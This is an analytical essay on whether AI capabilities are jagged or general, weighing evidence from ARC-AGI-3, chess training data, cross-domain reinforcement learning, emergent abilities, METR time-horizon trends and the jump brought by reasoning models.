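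Tests with new, unpublished problems are more informative. Chollet released the third version of his puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Each puzzle is a small game without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Ordinary people can solve all of the games, but at first the leading AI systems couldn't master any. Chollet told Metz that "AI does not have general intelligence" but has many different skills.

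Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 99.9 percent on non-public games. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent by December.

Astra's result depended heavily on the software around it. It scored 99.9 percent when the software kept its internal reasoning from one move to the next. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7 percent, and this fell to 38.6 percent with a medium amount of reasoning. Much of the shortfall with notes alone therefore came from losing track of its earlier thinking rather than from being unable to work out the games. Some apparent jaggedness may similarly come from the system around a model. Morris and colleagues allow for this by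 suggesting separate measurements of the model alone and the whole system.

Haznitrama and colleagues examined how people and models fail. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes until they find a token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. Eleven people scored 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. With a record of their earlier moves, they scored about 0.98, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models had a full record from the start, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a written description accompanied the picture. The description contained no new information, so GPT-5's difficulty was in using what the picture contained.

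On a different test, of visual patterns, people did far better with pictures than with strings of symbols, while models generally did better with the symbols. The models were from 2025 and the human groups were very small, but the results suggest that a task can be hard for a person and a model for quite different reasons.

### Who sets the yardstick

Some of the jaggedness comes from using humans as the standard. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". The average person has a z-score of 0 on every task by definition, so the human profile is perfectly smooth, even though people are very bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers and very good at recognising faces.

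In the invented example, one can also measure the average person against the five models. The models average 50 in chemistry and 45 at clocks, with standard deviations of about 21 and 14. The average person is then 0.4 standard deviations below the models' average in chemistry and 2.9 above it at clocks, which gives a J of about 1.6. Measured this way, human intelligence could also be described as jagged.

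A jagged profile does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, because a mind with a different history would probably find different things easy, even if it had the simple core Byrnes believes in. Tooby's view that minds are bundles of specialised programs also predicts uneven abilities, in people as well as in machines.

But the choice of yardstick doesn't explain every failure. The kiwi problem needs the same arithmetic with or without the irrelevant detail, so a model that solves only one version is inconsistent with itself. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical attempts. We would expect a system with a general method for such tasks to use it every time. These failures are better evidence against a fully general ability than the fact that models do worse than people at some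 things.

### Whether the gaps are closing

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing". The ARC puzzles are the best evidence for this. In the annual competition for the second version, the winning score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. Within about half a year, leading models went from failing the third version to completing it.

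There is also some evidence that stronger models fail more like people. Haznitrama and colleagues checked whether each of ten models struggled in the same places as their human volunteers. Typical agreement between two people was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Gemini 3 Pro also reached 0.79 and GPT-5 reached 0.72, while the other eight models were close to zero or negative. Gemini and GPT-5 were among the strongest of the ten, but two models are a small basis for a trend.

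Krakauer's results seem to show the opposite. On four tests, the general factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80 percent for models from the next six months and to 64 percent once companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. He thinks models are becoming more specialised underneath a general ability. But the last group contained only four models, and by then the best ones were near the maximum score on some of the tests, where small differences are mostly noise. Even if the trend is real, it means models differ more from each other, not necessarily from people.

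Another difficulty is that researchers look for gaps. ARC Prize says it aims to measure what still separates AI from general intelligence, and it makes a new version of its test when models catch up with the old one. People also pay more attention to tests that the best models fail. So there will always be a well-known test on which AI does badly, even if the number of such tests that anyone could write is shrinking.

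Ordinary work may be a better guide than puzzles to how uneven models' abilities are, because nobody chose it to make models fail. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its ability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Models of this generation can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so falling short at a research organisation's routine work shows a large gap between their abilities by any human measure.

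Someone who favors the scaling view can treat this gap as temporary, since AI systems looked just as bad on ARC-AGI-3 in March and had finished it by the autumn. A defender of the many-pieces view can answer that a company can work on any weakness a public test exposes, but preparing for the tasks inside a particular office is much harder.

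## Whether each skill needs its own training data

If a company can remove a weakness by training on it, models' strengths may come about in the same way. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, says it improved far more than it would have by default because someone at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess to the pretraining data. Some people had taken the improvement as a sign that GPT-4 was more intelligent in general. If most abilities come from added data like this, a language model is closer to Hanson's store of content than to a mind that can learn anything.

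OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) mentions in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written out as lists of moves. OpenAI used only games by players rated at least 1,800 Elo, about the level of a strong club player. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, cited this appendix to explain why only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess by November 2024.

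A model can learn to play decent chess from chess data alone, without any broader intelligence. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter transformer only on chess games. Within a day it played at 1,300 Elo, and 99.8 percent of its moves were legal. After a few more days it reached 1,500, less than 300 points below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a far larger general model.

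That comparison also complicates Karpathy's explanation, because it means one of the GPT-3.5 models played at nearly 1,800. OpenAI released that model after GPT-4 and hasn't said how much chess it learned from. Karpathy is probably right, but comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doesn't cleanly test the effect of adding chess data.

Chess skill can also depend on which positions a model has seen. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a 25-million-parameter model on 13.3 million chess puzzles, each paired with its best move. The model found a correct move in 81.7 percent of positions from new checkmate puzzles, compared with 27.9 percent for ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter general language model with extra training on chess games and websites. But when Tang trained the small model on 54,681 positions from games between versions of a chess engine, it found a correct move 2.2 percent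 of the time and often made illegal moves.

Tang concludes that such models match patterns and don't understand chess. The test puzzles weren't in the training data, so the successful model had learned something that carried over to new positions, at least of the same kind. The failed version was also trained on about 240 times fewer positions, so its failure could be due to the kind of position, the number, or both.

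### Skills that a program can check

Karpathy's broader theory is that ordinary software automates tasks that people can specify, while trained models automate tasks whose results people can verify. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which Karpathy says that to practise a task, a model must be able to start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each one. Programming exercises and chess meet these conditions, but setting a shop's prices doesn't, because the shop can't replay last year with different prices.

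In the 2026 talk, Karpathy added that a skill depends on how much a company cares about it. The written summary, which a language model drafted and Karpathy published, gives a rough formula for where a model will be unusually strong. It multiplies four factors: how verifiable the task is, how much the company has trained for it, how well the data covers it and how much money it is worth. This would explain why a model can reorganise a program of 100,000 lines but advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Karpathy also found that models couldn't simplify a small program of his beyond a certain point, and he suspects that nothing in their training rewards simple code.

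Nobody has measured the four factors, so it is easy to use them to explain any strength or weakness afterwards. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested part of the theory more strictly. They trained versions of one 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same number of prompts and the same training procedure, varying only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. One reward was the usual automatic check of the final answer. The other came from a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer and is not given the correct answer.

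| Prompts and reward | Mathematics test | Programming test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, program checks answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training a model by checking its final answers improved its conversation much less than rewarding good conversation did, as Karpathy's theory predicts. Another model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored only 30.3 percent on the conversation test, so more training of this kind doesn't seem to help. However, a language model judged the conversations, and it may favor some of the same responses as the reward model.

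The mathematics column fits the theory less well. Training on conversation, with no correct answers to check against, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems with checked answers. The checked training was ahead only on the hardest competition questions, scoring 14.3 percent against 11.7. A useful score therefore seems to matter more than a strict check. Karpathy allows for this, since he thinks almost any task can be made verifiable to some extent, for example by having several language models judge a piece of writing.

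### How often something appears in the training data

Two well-known studies measured how much performance depends on how often a concept or an answer appears in the training data. In 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues counted how often each of about 4,000 concepts appeared in five large collections of captioned images, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a bird adds 10 points, the next 10 points take 10,000 examples in total, and the 10 after that take 100,000. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for test images that closely resembled training images.

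Thomas McCoy and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023 on a task where frequency shouldn't matter. Decoding a shift cipher means moving every letter back by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so with a shift of one, "ifmmp" becomes "hello". The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely sequence of words. It also did better with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts.

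GPT-4 fell somewhere between a model that had fully learned the procedure, which would do equally well on likely and unlikely messages, and one that had only memorised common sentences, which would fail on nearly all the unlikely ones. A year later, McCoy's group tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. It was much better than GPT-4 at the unlikely messages, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the message was. It decoded 92 percent of the most likely messages and 47 percent of the least likely.

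### Reinforcement learning in one subject, tests in another

If each skill needs its own data, reinforcement learning in one subject shouldn't help much with others. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Yin's team used on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time, then tested it on four subjects. The logic problems were about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and there were 36 other kinds of puzzle. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added.

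| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any subject improved mathematics by a similar amount, but the model became good at logic only by training on logic. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is because the model had read a lot of mathematics during pretraining, and reinforcement learning on almost anything could bring that knowledge out. The model probably had much less knowledge of logic and puzzles to bring out. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that training on other subjects improved mathematics, code and science but did little for logic, simulation and work with tables.

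Some of this transfer may be less impressive than it looks, because part of the improvement probably came from the model learning to finish its answers properly. Yang's model started at about 40 percent on the mathematics test, but Yin and colleagues measured the same model at 71.6 percent on the same test with different settings. The science test gives four options per question, so guessing would score 25 percent. The model started at about 10 percent and was still below 20 after training on mathematics, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

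Other experiments found transfer that is harder to explain in this way. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil and Karuvally (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles whose answers must satisfy several rules at once. The share of hard olympiad-style mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent. Part of the gain came from a bonus they added for unusual correct solutions, since ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or go back and try another route.

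Transfer is also hard to predict. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games improved by 21.8 percent on algebra, even though it did poorly on the games. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on puzzles often helped with mathematics, but that training on a single set often made a model worse at programming. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

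Cheng and colleagues explain these results by treating an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In their idealised model, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that worked on the most similar training problems and drops the rest. If F is the set of strategies it keeps, the probability of choosing a strategy z in F afterwards is:

P(after)(z) = P(before)(z) / (total P(before) of all strategies in F)

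Suppose a model facing a new problem lists every case 40 percent of the time, guesses 30 percent, uses algebra 20 percent and draws a diagram 10 percent. If mathematics training leaves only listing cases and algebra, in the same proportions, the model will now use algebra 0.2 / 0.6, or 33 percent of the time. It will do better on a problem that needs algebra without having learned any new strategy. But it will never draw a diagram, so it can no longer solve a problem that needs one. Before training, it would almost certainly have solved such a problem in 32 attempts, because it had a 97 percent chance of drawing at least one diagram.

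The real models behave somewhat like this. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies the Qwen model used in a set of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of its answers used a strategy found in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may be new, or they may have been too rare to appear in 16 answers.

Models also transfer poorly from simple skills to combinations of them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had models practise operations on stored data, such as inserting an item into a list. Models that practised single operations got better at them but usually not at long sequences of them. Models that practised sequences got better at both.

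Part of this difference arises because small errors compound over a long sequence. But the gap was also wide when the model had to switch between inserting and deleting, or merge results from separate branches of a calculation. Combining skills therefore seems to be partly a separate skill that these models needed training on.

### Sutskever's two students

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever argued that models generalise much worse than people. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. A model might fix one bug and introduce another, then bring back the first when someone pointed out the second.

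Sutskever compared two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every known problem and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects the teams who design reinforcement learning tasks take their ideas from public tests, so models do better on the tests than at real work.

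Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that some people just have "it", which doesn't explain the difference. Patel suggested instead that pretraining gives a model something like the 10,000 hours, because the practice is already in the data. If so, pretraining may just cover a great deal rather than generalise especially well.

His other evidence is how much people learn from little data. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but doesn't make the mistakes that models make. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre. Sutskever attributes this partly to a value function, an internal sense of how well things are going, which lets the driver notice a mistake immediately. A model in standard reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps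 before it gets any signal. But he thinks adding a value function would only make training faster, so it can't fully explain the difference.

Sutskever said he had ideas about what the missing principle is but couldn't discuss them. He runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion to pursue its own research, so he has a stake in the view that scaling the current recipe isn't enough. His examples are also informal, and the one about the recurring bug describes models from 2025.

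### Skills that do transfer

Several results suggest that models can learn more than their data covers directly. In 2022, Freda Shi and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model school mathematics problems in ten languages besides English. It solved over 40 percent of the problems even in Swahili, which made up a tiny fraction of a percent of its training text. It can't have learned arithmetic from so little Swahili, so it must have applied what it had learned mostly in English. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere found that including computer code in pretraining improved scores on reasoning tests in ordinary language by about 8 percent.

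Models can also pick up a skill from a prompt, as GPT-3 did from a few solved examples. In 2024 Google researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials, though it did worse than that person at translating Kalamang into English. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in such experiments came from the example sentences and little came from the grammar explanations. A person who studies a grammar book presumably learns more from the explanations.

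Models can combine what they have learned into something new, since neither OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture nor the solutions to ARC Prize's non-public games can have been in any training data. But in mathematics and small games, a company can also generate practice problems and check the answers automatically, so these successes fit Karpathy's theory too. The Swahili and Kalamang results are better evidence against a strict need for data on each skill, because nobody had trained the models heavily on either language.

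### Comparing models with people

People can't play chess well without practice, so a model's need for chess data doesn't count against its being a general learner. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for a few seconds. A master could rebuild positions from real games far better than a beginner, but was hardly any better when the pieces stood at random. Human chess expertise depends on having seen the right kind of position, much as it did in Tang's model.

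People don't transfer skills between subjects very well either. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had volunteers practise estimating the areas of rectangles and found that this helped little with other shapes. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of whether chess lessons, music lessons or working memory exercises improve other mental abilities. Benefits were smaller in better-designed studies. By this standard, the 18-point gain in mathematics from puzzle training would be remarkable in a school, even if part of it came from better-formatted answers.

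People and language models differ mainly in how much data they need to learn chess. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) estimates that each game in its training data took about an hour. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on 16 million games, which at that rate would take about 1,800 years to play without a break. Someone who plays two games a day for five years plays 3,650 games, about 4,400 times fewer, and many such players are decent.

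This comparison is unfair to the model in two ways. The researchers deliberately gave it no knowledge of chess, so it had to work out the rules from lists of moves, whereas a person can be told the rules in a few minutes. The model also started from random weights, while a person who takes up chess has already spent years learning about objects, space, taking turns and what other people are trying to do. Sutskever made a similar point about driving. He remembers being excited about cars at five, and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive.

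A fairer comparison is between a pretrained model and an educated adult, when both are learning something new. In Yang's logic training, for example, the model made 600,000 attempts (eight answers to each of 5,000 puzzles on each of 15 passes), and its accuracy rose from 21 to 98 percent. An adult can usually get the idea from a few worked examples. But Yang and colleagues weren't trying to minimize attempts, and they used a small model. With Kalamang, a larger model learned from the same materials as a person and did almost as well in one direction of translation. So in some cases the gap between models and people is much smaller than the 200,000-fold difference in words, though it probably hasn't closed.

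Evolution may account for some of what remains. Sutskever accepts that it gave people a great deal for vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But nobody's distant ancestors did mathematics or wrote code. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he argues, they must have a better general way of learning, not only better starting knowledge.

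This argument is good but not conclusive, because new skills can reuse brain systems that evolved for other purposes. Reading is only a few thousand years old, but it relies on a part of the visual system that evolved to recognise objects, and mathematics may similarly build on an inherited sense of quantity and space. Schools also spend more than ten years teaching mathematics in an order worked out by others. Still, the genome has little room for detailed knowledge, which supports the idea that people have a better way of learning. Sutskever also mentions that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case people would be using more compute to make up for less data.

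### A general learning method and a general trained model

The forum essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* complains that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play 57 Atari games, couldn't play a 58th. This is true of each trained network, since DeepMind trained a separate one for each game. But the learning method is fairly general. DeepMind used the same method for all 57 games, and it would probably work on a 58th.

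The same distinction between a learning method and a trained system applies to language models, although a trained language model is far broader than a MuZero network. The chess example shows that GPT-4's abilities depended on what OpenAI had put into its data, but also that one learning method could absorb chess together with everything else, with no chess-specific machinery. Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things is about the method, while Hanson's claim that a mind needs a great deal of content is about the trained system. The need for chess data therefore supports Hanson without contradicting Yudkowsky.

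The method and the result are harder to separate in people, because people keep learning all their lives. Sutskever pointed out that a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns on the job, so a human being isn't a general intelligence in the sense of already being able to do every job. He therefore imagines a future superintelligence as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who could become a doctor or a programmer, rather than a mind that already knows both jobs.

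By that standard, current models fall short in how they learn new skills, not in needing to learn them. A model can learn from a prompt, but its parameters don't change, so it loses the skill once the prompt is gone. To make the skill last, engineers usually have to collect examples or build a set of tasks with automatic rewards, then train the model again. Patel contrasted this with how Sutskever teaches his researchers, by talking to them and showing them his code. They pick up his way of thinking without anyone designing a reward for each step.

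Defenders of the scaling view can answer that engineers already have a general method, and that it matters little whether a model learns a skill before or after its release. Byrnes would say that so much preparation is what we would expect if the method lacks something that brains have. The need for data on each skill doesn't favour either side much, but the number of examples favours Byrnes somewhat, because needing hundreds of thousands of attempts at a simple kind of puzzle is less surprising if a better method exists.

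## Whether gains have been gradual or sudden

Yudkowsky's view suggests that AI abilities should improve in steps, with slow stretches between a few large discoveries, while Hanson's suggests steady progress from thousands of small improvements, none of which adds much alone. Byrnes expects nothing dramatic until someone finds the missing core, and defenders of scaling expect progress to follow spending on compute.

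A smooth record of gains does little to separate Yudkowsky's view from Hanson's, because growth in compute can turn a single insight into steady progress. Suppose that one insight in 2017 gave researchers a design whose test scores rise 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. If the compute in the largest training runs doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year, which is about 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Scores would then rise about 6 points a year in a straight line, even if nobody had another idea. A field that found a dozen small tricks every year could produce the same line.

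A sudden step in ability doesn't prove that someone had an insight, either, because a company can produce one just by spending a great deal at once. On Epoch AI's index of model ability, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, while a version of GPT-3.5 from that June scored 113.0. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions GPT-4's record run at the top of the index, where no model passed it until February 2024, and then only by 0.3 points. That looks like a step followed by a plateau, but OpenAI had used more than 60 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, and as far as outsiders know, GPT-4 added no idea as important as the transformer.

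### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They listed dozens of examples, including the jump in arithmetic between the two largest GPT-3 models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford University argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. In a large collection of tasks called BIG-Bench, more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for sums that were nearly right, the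 scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks seem to show emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

A 20-step task, like the one in Byrnes's argument about reinforcement learning, also shows how a harsh score creates a jump. The table compares the chance of getting all 20 steps right at different levels of per-step reliability, and its last column gives the average number of steps completed before the first mistake.

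| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 20 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 18.0 |

When reliability per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of finishing every step rises almost sevenfold, while the average number of steps completed a little more than doubles. Even the "smooth" underlying quantity can look large or small depending on how it is expressed, since reliability rises by only a tenth while the rate of mistakes falls tenfold, from 10 percent to 1 percent. Lewis (2026) generalizes this objection in *General capability*. To call progress a big leap or a small increment, one needs a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and he argues that AI has no such scale.

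Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They noted that exact matching can hide gradual improvement, and that on several emergent tasks the loss was already falling in models that still scored no better than chance. But in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that, even with continuous measures, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and only then improved. Exact answers also matter in practice, for example in banking software, which has to get every digit right.

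Whether gains are gradual or sudden matters more for predicting what a larger model will do than for estimating how many insights intelligence requires. GPT-3's ability to add came from scale, whether or not it appeared suddenly, so the number of emergent abilities doesn't measure the number of insights.

### A smooth curve made of sudden gains

Real jumps in individual skills are also compatible with a smooth loss curve. In 2023 Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark, then at MIT, proposed a model in which a network's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, each of which it either has or lacks. The pieces differ in how often they are useful. In this model, a network learns the most useful pieces first, and a bigger network has room for more.

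Suppose the pieces are numbered from the most often needed to the least. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency pₖ with which the network needs piece k follows a power law:

pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Until the network learns a piece, it has some extra loss whenever the text calls for it. The extra loss that remains after it has learned n pieces is therefore proportional to the combined frequency of all the others, which for large n is roughly:

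L(n) − L∞ ∝ n^(−α)

If the number of pieces a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, its loss falls as a power of that number, which is the scaling law. The exponent α is the same one that describes how quickly pieces become rarer.

If α = 1, which keeps the numbers simple but is much larger than the exponent for real language models, the first piece removes 61 percent of the extra loss. After 10 pieces, 5.8 percent remains, and after 100, 0.6 percent. The tenth piece alone removes about 0.6 percentage points and the hundredth only 0.006. The network still learns the hundredth piece all at once, so a test of that skill alone would show a sudden jump from failure to success, but the change would be too small to notice on the overall curve.

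Michaud and colleagues confirmed the arithmetic on an artificial problem made of many small puzzles. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. In a family of public language models, they found that prediction of some words improved suddenly at a particular model size, while prediction of others improved gradually. They suggested that predicting the words that improved gradually draws on several pieces at once. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because nobody has a full list of the pieces in a real model.

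If the theory is right, a trained model resembles what Hanson described, a collection of many pieces of very unequal usefulness. But a single design and training procedure produced all of them. The smooth loss curve would then show that what the model learned has many parts, but not how many ideas researchers needed to build the learner.

### Time horizons

Loss is hard to relate to useful work, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure closer to such work. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes with the time people took. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains,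 the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it.

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the record much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. In its January revision, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and still found steady exponential growth, but with a shorter doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023. That is growth of about 7-fold a year, up from about 3.3-fold. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends upward but has no obvious step.

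The individual points are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Taken literally, these estimates imply a doubling time of two months. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the roughly 7.5 hours that the existing trend implied. METR had few very long tasks, and the best models could already do most of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

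ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty about the time people need for the tasks affects the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and they rose by 28 to 47 percent when the blogger included people's failed attempts. Such errors mostly shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. One exception would be if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the blogger couldn't check.

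However, equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024. If the horizon has kept doubling at least as fast since then, progress in ability has probably sped up more than the chart suggests.

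*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The smooth trend describes progress on well-specified tasks, mostly in software, and progress on other kinds of work may follow a different pattern.

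### Whether reasoning models produced a step

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. If reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model was a new insight, its effect should be visible in a broad measure of capability such as Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale. The table shows some of the models released around that date.

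| Model | Release date | Reasoning model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Yes | 136.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (new version) | 24 September 2024 | No | 132.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning and another to those with it. In mid-September 2024 the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. The reasoning line then rose by 14 points a year. By June 2026 this faster rate had added nearly 14 points more than the old rate would have, about three times the initial jump.

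The jump was visible but modest, and the change in slope mattered more. The data don't show clearly how abrupt the change was. The uncertainty ranges of the two lines overlap in September 2024. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. A jump plus a steeper line fit best overall on three of the measures, but on each of those, some smoothly accelerating curves fit about as well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which also fits poorly with a single clean break.

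The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't used reinforcement learning to train models for work under such tight limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration.

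This is some evidence for the few-insights view, because one change to the recipe steepened several trends at about the same time. But companies increased both reinforcement learning and the compute models used to answer questions within the same few months, which weakens this evidence. Compute for a new stage of training can also grow very fast at first because it starts from almost nothing, so part of the steeper slope may again be due to scale.

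More research labour can also speed up progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study of Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, the speed-up would have come from more work on existing methods, without a new insight about minds. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

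### A hacking test that went from no successes to all

The sharpest recent change is in computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far models can get in attacking them. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

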